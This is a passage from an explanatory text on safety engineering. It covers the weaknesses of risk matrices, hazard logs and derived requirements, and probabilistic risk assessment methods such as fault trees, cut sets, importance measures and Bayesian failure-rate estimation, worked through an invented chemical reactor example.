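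An explosion could kill someone, so H1 is Catastrophic. Pump A will probably stop several times in the plant's life, and the original design has nothing to stop pump B. Probable is therefore a reasonable first rating, which makes the risk High. A reliable trip might reduce the probability to Improbable, but the risk would still be Medium. The only better rating is a separate level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. The Department of Defense does not allow engineers to claim this level because of training, warnings or protective equipment.

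Software needs different treatment because engineers cannot use the history of other programs to estimate how often a new one will fail. The Department of Defense therefore combines the severity of the accident with the amount of control the software has over the equipment. The result determines how rigorously developers must design, analyse and test the software.

### What is wrong with risk matrices?

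The bands of a risk matrix are coarse. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (Duijm, 2009) gives an example matrix in which each middle frequency band spans a factor of 100. "Likely" covers once in 100 years to once in 10,000 years. On that scale, an engineer who ranked worksheet rows instead of hazards could badly underrate H1. If each of its six original causes would lead to an explosion once in 200 years, each row would be "Likely", but together they would cause an explosion about once in 33 years, which is "Frequent". This is a good reason to merge the rows before ranking them.

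Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as Frequent, but each small spill is Negligible and each large one is at least Marginal. An older version of the military matrix therefore rated the small spills Medium and the large ones High, although the small spills release five times as much fuel. With the same severity ratings, the 2012 matrix still ranks them in the wrong order, as Medium and Serious.

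Cox found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more frequent hazards are the less severe ones, as they often are. A two-by-two matrix shows this. Suppose an engineer scores probability and loss from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 high, and that the two scores for every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is low on both scales, so it is rated Low, with an expected loss of 0.14. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.1 is high on one scale, so it is rated Medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. In this set, every Medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every Low one.

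The ratings also depend on who makes them. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, an account of the European Food Safety Authority's methods, cites Ball and Watt's 2013 finding that different people rated risks very differently. Caseley and colleagues found that their two contractors agreed on severity for 23 of 35 shared hazards. Some of the disagreement, though, reflected real differences between the designs, such as more toxic materials in one.

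Defenders of the risk matrix mostly accept that it measures risk poorly, but value it for other reasons. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices keep decision-makers focused on the highest risks and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first. Supporters also say that matrices present risks clearly, but the evidence for this is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which a matrix was not always better than text.

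Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is hard at the concept stage, when there may be no design to model but an engineer still has to decide what to examine first. Using a matrix for screening seems fair, provided that nobody removes a hazard from the list because of its colour. A matrix is not a sound basis for choosing between two expensive safeguards, because the choice may depend on differences that the bands do not show. Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, adds that the process industries have no standard for these matrices and have not validated them, so each company must calibrate its own.

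### From a hazard to a safety requirement

Once the engineer has ranked a hazard, the next step is to decide what the design must do about it. The Department of Defense lists the options in order of decreasing effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add an engineered safeguard, such as a trip.
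4. Add a warning device.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Engineers should avoid relying on the last option alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. For H1, the HazOp team proposed trips and alarms, which are the third and fourth options. It did not ask whether a different process could make C without the danger, or whether a mechanical link between the pumps could keep B below A. Somebody should consider both ideas before the trip is accepted.

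A derived safety requirement is a requirement that engineers work out from a hazard. Four follow from H1:

- R1: If the measured flow of A does not exceed the measured flow of B, the trip stops pump B.
- R2: The sensor for A is as close to the reactor as possible.
- R3: The trip stops the flow of B before the amount of B in the reactor can reach the amount of A.
- R4: Pump B stays off until an operator confirms that the reactor contains enough A.

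R1 compares the flows of A and B, so it covers a pump B that runs too fast as well as a low flow of A. The team had first proposed tripping only on a low flow of A. The comparison means the plant also needs a flow meter on the line for B.

The Department of Defense expects the contractor to define how to verify each requirement and to put approved requirements into the hardware and software specifications. Otherwise, a programmer who never reads the hazard log might write a trip that automatically restarts pump B.

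### A complete hazard log entry

A hazard log records what engineers have done about each hazard and how they know it worked. The Department of Defense calls it a hazard tracking system. The example entry below, for H1, uses most of that system's required fields. The initials belong to members of BSI's example team.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: B reaches or exceeds A in the reactor |
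| System and mode | Reactor and both feed lines, in continuous operation; start-up and shutdown still to be examined |
| Design version | Flow sheet as used in the HazOp; trip program not yet written |
| Causes | Loss or reduction of A; reverse flow; wrong material in tank A; pump B too fast |
| Possible accident | Explosion in the reactor |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, Probable: High |
| Target risk | Catastrophic, Improbable: Medium |
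| Controls | Trip on pump B; low-flow alarm; low-level alarm and trip on tank A; analysis of each delivery |
| Requirements | R1 to R4 |
| Owner | JK, with actions for MG and DH |
| Evidence needed | Review or proof of the trip's logic; timed test of the complete trip; inspection of the sensor's position; PRA result; delivery records |
| Status | Open: nobody has calculated the response time for R3 |
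| Risk acceptance | None; required before start-up |
| History | Entered at concept stage; causes and controls added after the HazOp meeting of 15 December 1998 |

The entry lists the analysis of deliveries separately because the trip cannot detect the wrong material in tank A. The flow meter would show a normal flow of the wrong liquid.

The worksheet divided the actions for H1 among three people. JK was to arrange the flow measurement and the trip, DH the position of the sensor, and MG the tank alarm and the speed of the trip. All three could have finished their actions without anyone checking that the parts worked together, so the log lists JK as responsible for the whole hazard.

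JK cannot close the entry as soon as a contractor fits the trip. The Department of Defense requires engineers to verify that each control is in place and to validate that it works, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection. A person with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. If that risk is High or Serious, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before it is accepted.

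Caseley and colleagues report that their two contractors spent 165 and 200 hours on the initial set-up of a hazard log. They also cite Watt, who plotted hazards from identification to closure and found the trend a useful indicator for managing project safety.

### What reopens an entry

The evidence in a log applies to a particular version of the design. Suppose the plant's owners fit a larger impeller to pump B to raise output. The trip's program has not changed, but B now enters the reactor faster, so the timed test no longer shows that the trip meets R3. JK should reopen the entry and repeat the calculation and the test. The Department of Defense suggests including safety staff in the process that approves modifications, so that they hear about such changes.

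Some changes never go through an approval process. BSI recommends periodic reviews to counter "creeping change", the gradual drift of a plant away from its documented design. It says many accidents have followed small local modifications that had unforeseen effects elsewhere.

Incidents and operating data can also show that an earlier judgement was wrong. If pump A stops four times in its first year, the engineers must revise their estimate of how often the plant depends on the trip. If the trip fails a routine test, they must reconsider its reliability even if there has been no accident. An accident at a similar plant may reveal a cause that nobody had listed. Under Department of Defense rules, someone must formally accept the risk again if it turns out to be higher than previously thought.

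### How analysts use the log

The analysts who build the PRA start largely from the log. They look for initiating events among the causes of H1 and model its controls as safeguards. Once they have calculated a frequency for the explosion, JK can replace the rough rating of Probable or Improbable with that number.

To verify the trip's program formally, engineers can start by turning requirements R1 and R4 into properties of the program, but R2 concerns the position of a sensor on a pipe, which no proof about the program can establish. JK should log the assumption that the readings represent what enters the reactor, with the name of the person who will inspect the sensor and keep it calibrated.

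## How does probabilistic risk assessment turn hazards into accident frequencies?

The hazard log entry for H1, the state in which B reaches or exceeds A in the reactor, describes likelihood only with a word such as "Probable". In a PRA, analysts combine the causes listed in the entry with failures of the controls to form accident scenarios, then estimate how often each scenario will happen.

### Risk as a set of triplets

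The usual definition of risk in PRA comes from two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s has a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the full set of these triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … }

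Kaplan and Garrick define risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses the same questions, according to *WASH-1400*, a history of the Reactor Safety Study (Bartel, 2016). Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the set of scenarios and their consequences, without the likelihoods. A HazOp worksheet contains roughly the same information, so the analyst's main addition is the likelihood of each scenario, p.

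Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected that no list of scenarios can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding a category called "other" to the list. The analyst would estimate its likelihood from the fact that no such scenario has happened. They also argued that incompleteness is no reason to reject reactors in particular, since any analysis of the alternatives would have the same limitation.

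Neither reply settles the matter. If "other" accidents happened once in 100 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 years, so a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. The second reply works best when the alternatives are equally familiar, because a new process probably has more unlisted scenarios than one that has run for decades.

### Choosing initiating events

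The analyst searches the hazard log for events that could start an accident. Events that need the same safeguards can share one analysis. For example, an empty tank, a stopped pump and a blocked line are all causes of H1 that cut off the flow of A, and the same trip should respond to each. The wrong material in tank A needs a separate analysis, because the trip cannot detect it.

The example below covers only loss of A's flow. All the numbers are invented, and the trip is simplified to a flow sensor, the logic that determines when to act, and a contactor, the switch that cuts power to pump B.

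| Event | Symbol | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Tank A runs empty | T | 0.05 a year |
| Pump A stops | P | 0.2 a year |
| The line for A blocks | L | 0.05 a year |
| The sensor fails | S | 0.01 per demand |
| The logic fails | G | 0.001 per demand |
| The contactor fails | K | 0.005 per demand |

The first three values are frequencies that add up to 0.3 a year, or about one loss of flow every three years. The other three are probabilities of failure on demand, the chance that a part does not work when the flow of A stops.

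### Drawing the event tree

An event tree divides at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. To find its frequency, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path. The analyst must estimate each probability given what has already happened on the path.

The example plant has only one safeguard in this analysis, so its tree has two paths:

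- The trip works, pump B stops, and the plant loses production.
- The trip fails, pump B keeps running, and the reactor explodes.

The second path is pessimistic, since it gives no credit to the alarms or to an operator who notices the problem in time.

Event trees for reactors are larger. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a simple one that begins with a broken pipe draining cooling water from the reactor. The protection system should shut the reactor down, either of two emergency pumps should replace the water, and another system should then keep removing heat. Three paths end in core damage. Both pumps fail in one, and in the other two, one pump works but the later heat removal fails. If the reactor does not shut down, the analyst continues in a separate event tree, because the outcome then depends on other systems.

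With four yes-or-no branches, this tree could have had 16 paths. It has fewer because some branches make no difference. If the first pump works, for example, the analyst does not need to consider the second.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the Reactor Safety Study, earlier safety analysts specified enough backup equipment to ensure a minimum level of operation but did not consider what would happen if a safety system failed completely. The study instead treated every failure as possible and gave each a probability. Most of the resulting sequences were too unlikely to affect the overall risk, so a large part of the work was finding the few that did.

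### Building a fault tree for each safeguard

The event tree needs a probability that the trip fails. To calculate it, the analyst builds a fault tree, starting from "the trip fails to stop pump B" and working back to causes for which data exist. Two kinds of gate connect the events:

- An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above.
- An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen.

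The trip's fault tree has a single OR gate, since the trip fails if its sensor, logic or contactor fails. For two events X and Y, the probabilities are:

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

If X and Y are independent, P(Y given X) equals P(Y), and the analyst can multiply P(X) by P(Y) to get the probability that both happen. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, that the true probability may be much larger than this product if the events are dependent. In the extreme case, Y happens whenever X does, and the second component adds no protection. Common-cause failure, in which several components fail for one shared reason, is therefore a serious problem for this calculation.

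The handbook tells analysts to look for the immediate cause of each event instead of jumping ahead to a likely root cause. In its example, a pump fills a tank with fluid. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it after 60 seconds if the switch fails. Both stop the pump through the same relay. If that relay sticks closed, the pump keeps running and the tank bursts, even though the switch and timer both work.

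Vesely and colleagues often taught with this example. Their students' most common mistake was to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and miss the relay. With the handbook's illustrative probabilities, the relay accounts for 86% of the chance of a burst.

### Finding the minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together are enough to cause the accident, but are not enough if any one of them does not happen.

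To find the cut sets for the explosion, the analyst joins the causes of lost flow to the causes of trip failure:

- The reactor explodes (AND)
  - A's flow is lost (OR)
    - Tank A runs empty (T)
    - Pump A stops (P)
    - The line for A blocks (L)
  - The trip fails (OR)
    - The sensor fails (S)
    - The logic fails (G)
    - The contactor fails (K)

In Boolean algebra, a plus sign stands for OR and a dot for AND, so the tree becomes:

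Explosion = (T + P + L) · (S + G + K)

Multiplying out the brackets gives nine pairs, each of which is a minimal cut set:

Explosion = T·S + T·G + T·K + P·S + P·G + P·K + L·S + L·G + L·K

The algebra is more useful when the same event appears in two places. Suppose that pump A and the trip share an electrical supply, W, while pump B has its own. A power failure would then both stop the flow of A and disable the trip:

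Explosion = (T + P + L + W) · (S + G + K + W)

Two rules simplify the result. W·W = W, because a power failure combined with itself is just a power failure, and W + W·S = W, because if W is enough to cause the explosion, it does not matter whether the sensor has failed too. They remove every pair that contains W, leaving the original nine pairs and W by itself.

If the shared supply failed once in ten years, the explosion frequency would be more than 0.1 a year. An analyst who calculated the two brackets separately and multiplied them would get only about 0.4 × 0.016 = 0.0064 a year. The power is off so little of the year that the outages hardly change the trip's average reliability, but the plant needs the trip at exactly those times.

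Analysts can find the cut sets of a small tree by hand, but larger trees need a computer program. The Idaho National Laboratory developed one such program, SAPHIRE, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The number of cut sets can grow very quickly. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets.

Programs therefore often discard cut sets that contain many events or have very low probabilities. In the Reactor Safety Study, analysts kept only cut sets with one or two events when calculating the effect of independent failures. Leaving out the larger sets usually changes the answer very little, since three independent failures are much less likely than two. But the handbook warns that analysts cannot determine the total probability they have discarded, and that they must search the larger sets separately for shared causes.

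### Multiplying and adding

For each cut set in the example plant, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that the part of the trip has failed.

| Cut set | Calculation | Explosions per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stops and sensor fails | 0.2 × 0.01 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Pump stops and contactor fails | 0.2 × 0.005 | 0.001 | 21% |
| Tank empties and sensor fails | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0005 | 10% |
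| Line blocks and sensor fails | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.0005 | 10% |
| Tank empties and contactor fails | 0.05 × 0.005 | 0.00025 | 5% |
| Line blocks and contactor fails | 0.05 × 0.005 | 0.00025 | 5% |
| Pump stops and logic fails | 0.2 × 0.001 | 0.0002 | 4% |
| Tank empties and logic fails | 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.00005 | 1% |
| Line blocks and logic fails | 0.05 × 0.001 | 0.00005 | 1% |
| Total | 0.3 × 0.016 | 0.0048 | 100% |

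Each row must contain exactly one frequency, because multiplying two would give a meaningless result in events per year squared. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* lists "initiator and enabler theory" among the later additions to the method. This theory separates the events that start an accident from those that allow it to continue.

The total of 0.0048 explosions a year is equivalent to one in about 208 years. Over a working life of 25 years, the chance of an explosion is about 11%, which is high for an event that could kill someone. Without the trip, the frequency would be 0.3 a year, so the trip makes the explosion about 60 times less frequent.

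The total also leaves out every cause of H1 other than lost flow, and the table does not show that they are missing. If the wrong material got past the delivery checks once in 500 years and always caused an explosion, it would add 0.002 a year and raise the total by more than 40%.

Adding the cut sets is a shortcut, because two of them can occur together and the sum then counts the same accident twice. Analysts call this the rare-event approximation:

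P(accident) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

Here M₁ to Mₙ are the minimal cut sets. For the trip alone, the sum is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.016. The exact answer is one minus the chance that all three parts work:

1 − (0.99 × 0.999 × 0.995) = 0.0159

According to Vesely and colleagues, the approximation is generally within 10% of the true value when the result is below 0.1, and any error makes the system look slightly less safe than it is. This accounts only for error in the arithmetic, and dependence between failures can make the true probability much higher than the calculated one.

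The shortcut becomes inaccurate when failures are likely. If an earthquake gave each of the trip's three parts a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the sum would be 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The exact answer is 0.875. Vaishanav, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), found that errors from the usual simplifying assumptions are negligible for the events a nuclear plant is designed to withstand, but can be significantly larger for more extreme ones. Analysts can avoid the approximation by using a binary decision diagram, which breaks the tree into yes-or-no paths that cannot overlap.

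### Attaching consequences

The explosion's frequency is only part of a triplet. The analyst must also estimate the harm, which may depend on further events, such as whether anyone is nearby. Suppose one operator works close to the reactor 10% of the time and would die if it exploded then. The plant then has three scenarios.

| Scenario | Frequency per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of A is lost and the trip works | 0.295 | Lost production |
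| Flow is lost, the trip fails and nobody is near | 0.00432 | Reactor destroyed |
| Flow is lost, the trip fails and the operator is near | 0.00048 | Reactor destroyed, one death |

The scenarios must not overlap, or the analyst will count some accidents twice. To find how often accidents cause at least a given level of harm, the analyst adds the frequencies of all scenarios at least that severe. At this plant, accidents that destroy the reactor or do worse happen 0.0048 times a year, and accidents that cause a death happen 0.00048 times a year. Plotting these frequencies against the level of harm gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The Reactor Safety Study used such curves to show how often accidents of various kinds would kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people.

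Many engineers instead reduce risk to a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, describes the often-used definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick considered this misleading and preferred probability "and" consequence. Multiplication assigns the same risk to an accident that kills one person every year and one that kills 1,000 people every 1,000 years. A community might reasonably treat them differently, since the second could destroy a whole town. The single number is still convenient for comparing the costs and benefits of many small measures, as long as the full curve remains available.

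### Which parts matter most?

Once the analyst has the cut sets, it is easy to calculate how much each part contributes to the risk. Vesely and colleagues add up the cut sets that contain the part and divide by the total. Analysts call this ratio the Fussell-Vesely importance. The sensor appears in three cut sets:

Fussell-Vesely importance of the sensor = (0.002 + 0.0005 + 0.0005) ÷ 0.0048 = 0.625

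The sensor therefore contributes to 62.5% of the explosion frequency. A perfect sensor would reduce the frequency from 0.0048 to 0.0018 a year.

Risk achievement worth measures how much worse things would be if the part had certainly failed. With a dead sensor the trip never works, so every loss of flow leads to an explosion:

Risk achievement worth of the sensor = 0.3 ÷ 0.0048 = 62.5

The two answers have the same digits only because the sensor's failure probability is 0.01. The two measures give quite different results for the trip's other parts.

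| Part | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 62.5% | 62.5 |
| Contactor | 31% | 62.5 |
| Logic | 6% | 62.5 |

All three parts have the same risk achievement worth because losing any one of them disables the trip. The logic contributes little to the risk today only because it is so reliable. A manager who saw its Fussell-Vesely importance of 6% and stopped testing it could lose the whole safeguard without noticing. Davis, Denning and Saltos, in a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommend risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need to stay reliable. To decide what to improve, they use risk reduction worth, which compares the present risk with the risk if the feature were perfect.

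The same calculation can show how serious a past fault was. In Lochbaum's example, inspectors find that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, so analysts set its chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk for that period. If the example plant's sensor had been broken for six months, the expected number of explosions in that time would have been 0.15 instead of 0.0024, even if pump A had happened never to stop.

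Nuclear companies use importance measures to decide which equipment needs special treatment, such as stricter testing. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives one set of thresholds. Equipment is highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. It is also highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 100. All three parts of the example trip would qualify. Other companies used different thresholds, and the committee noted that nobody knew how the choice of thresholds related to the actual frequency of accidents.

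The committee also warned that a group of parts can matter a lot even when each part seems unimportant. Suppose the plant fits a second sensor, so that the trip works if either sensor does. If the sensors fail independently, the explosion frequency falls to about 0.0018 a year. Each sensor's risk achievement worth is then only about 2.6, because the other can still trigger the trip, but the pair's is about 164. Relaxing maintenance on "low-importance" sensors would affect both at once.

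Gaps in the PRA also distort importance measures. If the analyst has left out fires, equipment that mainly protects against fire will look unimportant. The committee therefore wanted a panel of experts who had been told the measures' limits to make the final decision. That seems right for the example plant too, where the analysis of deliveries protects against the wrong material but has no importance in a model of lost flow.

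### The three levels of a nuclear PRA

For a nuclear plant, the chain of events from a failed component to a harmed member of the public is much longer. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Bedford and Cooke, 2001) describes three levels of study, each building on the one before.

A Level 1 PRA estimates how often a reactor core will be damaged. Analysts draw event trees for broken pipes, power cuts and other initiating events, build fault trees for the safety systems, and add up the frequencies of the paths that end in core damage. They also study human error and external events such as earthquakes. Lochbaum gives an example result of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in about 26,000 years of operation for one reactor.

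Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material. At Level 2, analysts estimate how often the material will escape. They use a second set of event trees, which start from a damaged core and follow what happens to the building. The Reactor Safety Study covered steam explosions, burning hydrogen, excess pressure, leaks, and a molten core that melts through the base. The results include how much material escapes, what it contains, when it escapes and at what height.

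The Level 2 analysis depends on what failed at Level 1. One of the safety functions in the study's event trees removes heat from the containment building after an accident, to stop the pressure from rising too far. If this function fails at Level 1, the building is more likely to fail at Level 2. The analyst must therefore include in Level 2 a record of which safeguards failed, as well as the frequency of core damage.

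At Level 3, analysts estimate the harm to people and the environment. They model how wind and groundwater would spread the released material, and how it would enter the food chain and affect people's health. The harm depends heavily on weather and population, since the same release could pass over farmland or a city. Bedford and Cooke would also include the cost of cleaning up, moving people and losing the use of land.

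An operator comparing two designs for an emergency pump may need only Level 1, but a government assessing the risk to a nearby town needs all three levels. Results from different levels are not comparable, because a nuclear "accident frequency" may refer to damaged cores, releases or deaths.

### Timing, repair and feedback

Event trees and fault trees mostly show whether something happens, not when. The example plant's tree has one branch for a trip that works and one for a trip that fails, and a trip that stops pump B too late belongs on the second. The analyst therefore has to calculate how long the reactor can safely run without new A, and count the trip as working only if it stops pump B within that time.

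Timing also affects the explosion frequency. Suppose that the excess of A in the reactor lasts ten minutes after the flow stops, and that when the trip fails, operators take ten minutes on average to notice and stop pump B by hand. If their response times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that they take too long is:

P(too late) = e^(−10/10) = 0.37

The explosion frequency falls from 0.0048 to about 0.0018 a year. If the excess lasted 20 minutes, the frequency would fall to about 0.0006. An analyst can add "operator stops pump B in time" to the event tree as another safeguard, with a failure probability of 0.37. But the analyst has to get that number from outside the tree, and must remember to change it if a larger pump makes the excess run out sooner.

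Static trees usually treat repair as an average. A hidden fault in the trip's sensor remains until the next test. Vesely and colleagues show that a part with a low failure rate λ, tested at intervals of T, has an average chance of about λT/2 of being out of order. For a sensor that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year, this is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, the value in the example. The actual chance rises from almost zero just after a test to about 0.02 just before the next. The average is reasonable if pump A is equally likely to stop at any time of year. It would be too low if the pump tended to stop in late summer and staff tested the sensor every autumn.

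Feedback is harder to handle in a fault tree, where each event's causes sit below it and an event cannot be among its own causes. If too much B entered the reactor, the reaction might raise the pressure. The HazOp team noted that high pressure could push the reactor's contents back towards tank A, which would reduce the flow of A further. The analyst has to cut this loop, usually by assuming that once the feedback starts, it ends in an explosion.

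Dynamic PRA deals with these problems by modelling how the system changes over time. One approach uses a set of states and the rates at which the system moves between them. In a course on dependable systems, the Hasso Plattner Institute (2013) contrasts such state-based models, including Markov chains and Petri nets, with component-based models such as fault trees. For the example plant, the states might be "normal", "A stopped, B running", "both stopped" and "exploded". Repairs can return the plant to an earlier state, which a fault tree cannot represent directly. A dynamic fault tree adds gates for events that matter only in a certain order. For example, no accident follows if the contactor fails after it has stopped pump B.

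In a dynamic event tree, the analyst connects the possible failures to a computer simulation of the plant, which calculates flows, temperatures and pressures from moment to moment. Whenever a part might fail or an operator might act, the simulation splits into separate runs that each continue from the current conditions. The analyst doesn't have to treat feedback separately, because the equations for pressure and flow already include it.

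Dynamic methods need far more computing and information. Three events that either happen or don't give eight combinations, but if each could happen at any of 20 moments, the case where all three occur has 8,000 possible timings. The analyst also needs a trustworthy physical model and data on how quickly people respond, and reviewers will find thousands of simulated histories harder to check than a page of cut sets. For the example plant, the analyst could sensibly keep the static trees and use a simulation to find how long the excess of A lasts. A full dynamic PRA is easier to justify when the order of events or the physical feedback could change which scenarios dominate the risk.

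## Where do the probabilities come from, and how is their uncertainty handled?

The example plant's fault tree contains only invented numbers. An analyst assessing a real plant needs real ones, and early attempts at reactor risk assessment failed partly because these were hard to get. Bartel describes how General Electric, which ran the Hanford plutonium reactors, proposed in 1953 to calculate the probability of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would cause it. Eight months later the company concluded it could not get realistic results. Its failure records did not suit the calculation, and none of its statisticians or engineers knew both statistics and the reactors.

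### Records, databases, tests and judgement

A plant's own records are usually the most relevant evidence because they cover the same equipment, fluids and maintenance staff. The analyst needs the number of failures and the exposure, which is years of operation for an initiating event and number of demands for a safeguard. Counting failures takes some interpretation. If pump A stopped because tank A was empty, the event belongs under "tank A runs empty", and recording it as a pump failure too would count it twice.

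One plant rarely has enough failures to give a good estimate, so analysts also use generic databases that pool the records of many plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains industry-average figures for components and initiating events at American reactors, mostly from data since 1998. But pooled data describe an average plant, and a flow sensor that works well in clean water may perform much worse in a chemical that forms crystals.

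Tests can supply some of the missing data, especially for new equipment, but a test bench may not reproduce the dirt, heat and vibration of a working plant.

When analysts have no suitable records or tests, they ask experts. A careful analyst asks each expert for a best estimate and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Many people give ranges that are too narrow. Bedford and Cooke describe the classical model, in which the analyst also asks questions from the same field whose answers are known. If only four of ten true answers fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, the analyst gives that expert little weight. The analyst gives the most weight to experts whose ranges are narrow but still contain the true answer about 90% of the time. This is better than weighting all experts equally, although an expert who does well on questions with known answers may do worse on a failure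 that nobody has seen.

### Estimating a rate from very few failures

Suppose pump A has stopped once in 20 years. Dividing one by 20 gives an estimate of 0.05 stops a year. If the pump had never stopped, the same division would give zero, which isn't credible.

Analysts avoid this problem with Bayesian estimation. They start with a prior distribution, which describes what they believe about the failure rate before they see the records. They then give more weight to the rates that make the records more likely:

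updated belief ∝ prior belief × likelihood of the records

If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the likelihood of n failures in T years is proportional to λⁿ × e^(−λT). An analyst with no other information often uses the Jeffreys prior, which for a failure rate is proportional to 1/√λ. One reason for choosing it is that the analyst reaches the same conclusion whether the calculation uses the failure rate or the average time between failures. The updated distribution then has a simple mean:

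estimated rate = (n + 0.5) ÷ T

One failure in 20 years gives 1.5 ÷ 20 = 0.075 a year, and no failures gives 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 a year.

The true rate could be far from these averages. The 90% range runs from about 0.009 to 0.2 a year after one failure, and from about 0.0001 to 0.1 after none, a factor of nearly 1,000. The choice of prior matters most when there are few failures. An analyst who considered all rates equally likely at the start would replace 0.5 with 1 in the formula, which doubles the estimate for a pump that has never failed. After 20 failures, the two estimates differ by only about 2%.

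For a safeguard, the analyst counts demands instead of years. With the Jeffreys prior, n failures in N demands give an estimate of (n + 0.5) ÷ (N + 1). A sensor that passed 100 tests without a failure has an estimated failure probability of about 0.005.

A prior can also carry information from other plants. A training course from the NRC uses a prior for the loss of outside power at a reactor that is equivalent to 1.58 losses in 43.96 years of reactor operation, or about 0.036 a year. If one plant then lost power twice in ten years of operation, its estimate would be:

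(1.58 + 2) ÷ (43.96 + 10) = 0.066 a year

This estimate lies between the industry average and the plant's own rate of 0.2 a year. As the plant collects more data, its own record has more influence on the estimate.

Critics of early PRAs objected that the necessary data did not exist. Garrick, one of the two consultants who defined risk as a set of triplets, thinks they took a statistical view of a problem that needed a probabilistic one. He quotes his colleague Stan Kaplan, who called probability "the science of handling the lack of data". Kaplan's argument works well for pumps, where even a few records improve the estimate, but it is weaker for an event that has never happened, because the estimate then comes almost entirely from the prior.

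### Common-cause failure and the second sensor

Adding a second flow sensor, so that either one can trigger the trip, would reduce the explosion frequency to about 0.0018 a year if the sensors failed independently. Both would then fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per demand.

Real sensors have things in common. One technician may calibrate both incorrectly. Requirement R2 puts both close to the reactor, so crystals of A could block both. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, in which the analyst assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures have a shared cause that disables both sensors. For a sensor with total failure probability Q:

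P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With β = 0.1 and Q = 0.01, the result is:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The pair is therefore about 11 times more likely to fail than the independent calculation suggests, and shared causes account for more than 90% of its failures. The explosion frequency becomes:

0.3 × (0.0011 + 0.001 + 0.005) ≈ 0.0021 a year

The second sensor has reduced the frequency from 0.0048 to about 0.0021 a year. A third sensor of the same kind would hardly help, since the model assumes that a shared cause would disable it too. The contactor now accounts for about 70% of the trip's failures, so the owners should improve it next.

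The main difficulty is estimating β. At these values, a shared cause would disable both sensors about once in 1,000 demands. With one test a year, it might take 1,000 years to observe this at a single plant, so analysts take β from the records of many plants and adjust it by judgement. Designers can reduce β by using two types of sensor or having different technicians calibrate them.

The beta-factor model is also crude for larger groups. A shared cause might disable only two of four sensors, and analysts can represent this with more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model. A value of β from normal operation may be too low for an emergency. Vaishanav notes that dependent failures become more likely in events more extreme than a plant's designers allowed for.

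### Estimating human error

People can cause accidents or stop them, so a PRA also needs probabilities of human error, which analysts estimate by human reliability analysis (HRA). Suppose the flow of A stops and the trip fails, but a low-flow alarm sounds. An operator must notice the alarm, realise that pump B is still running, and press its stop button. The analyst breaks the task into these steps and gives each step or group of steps a base error probability.

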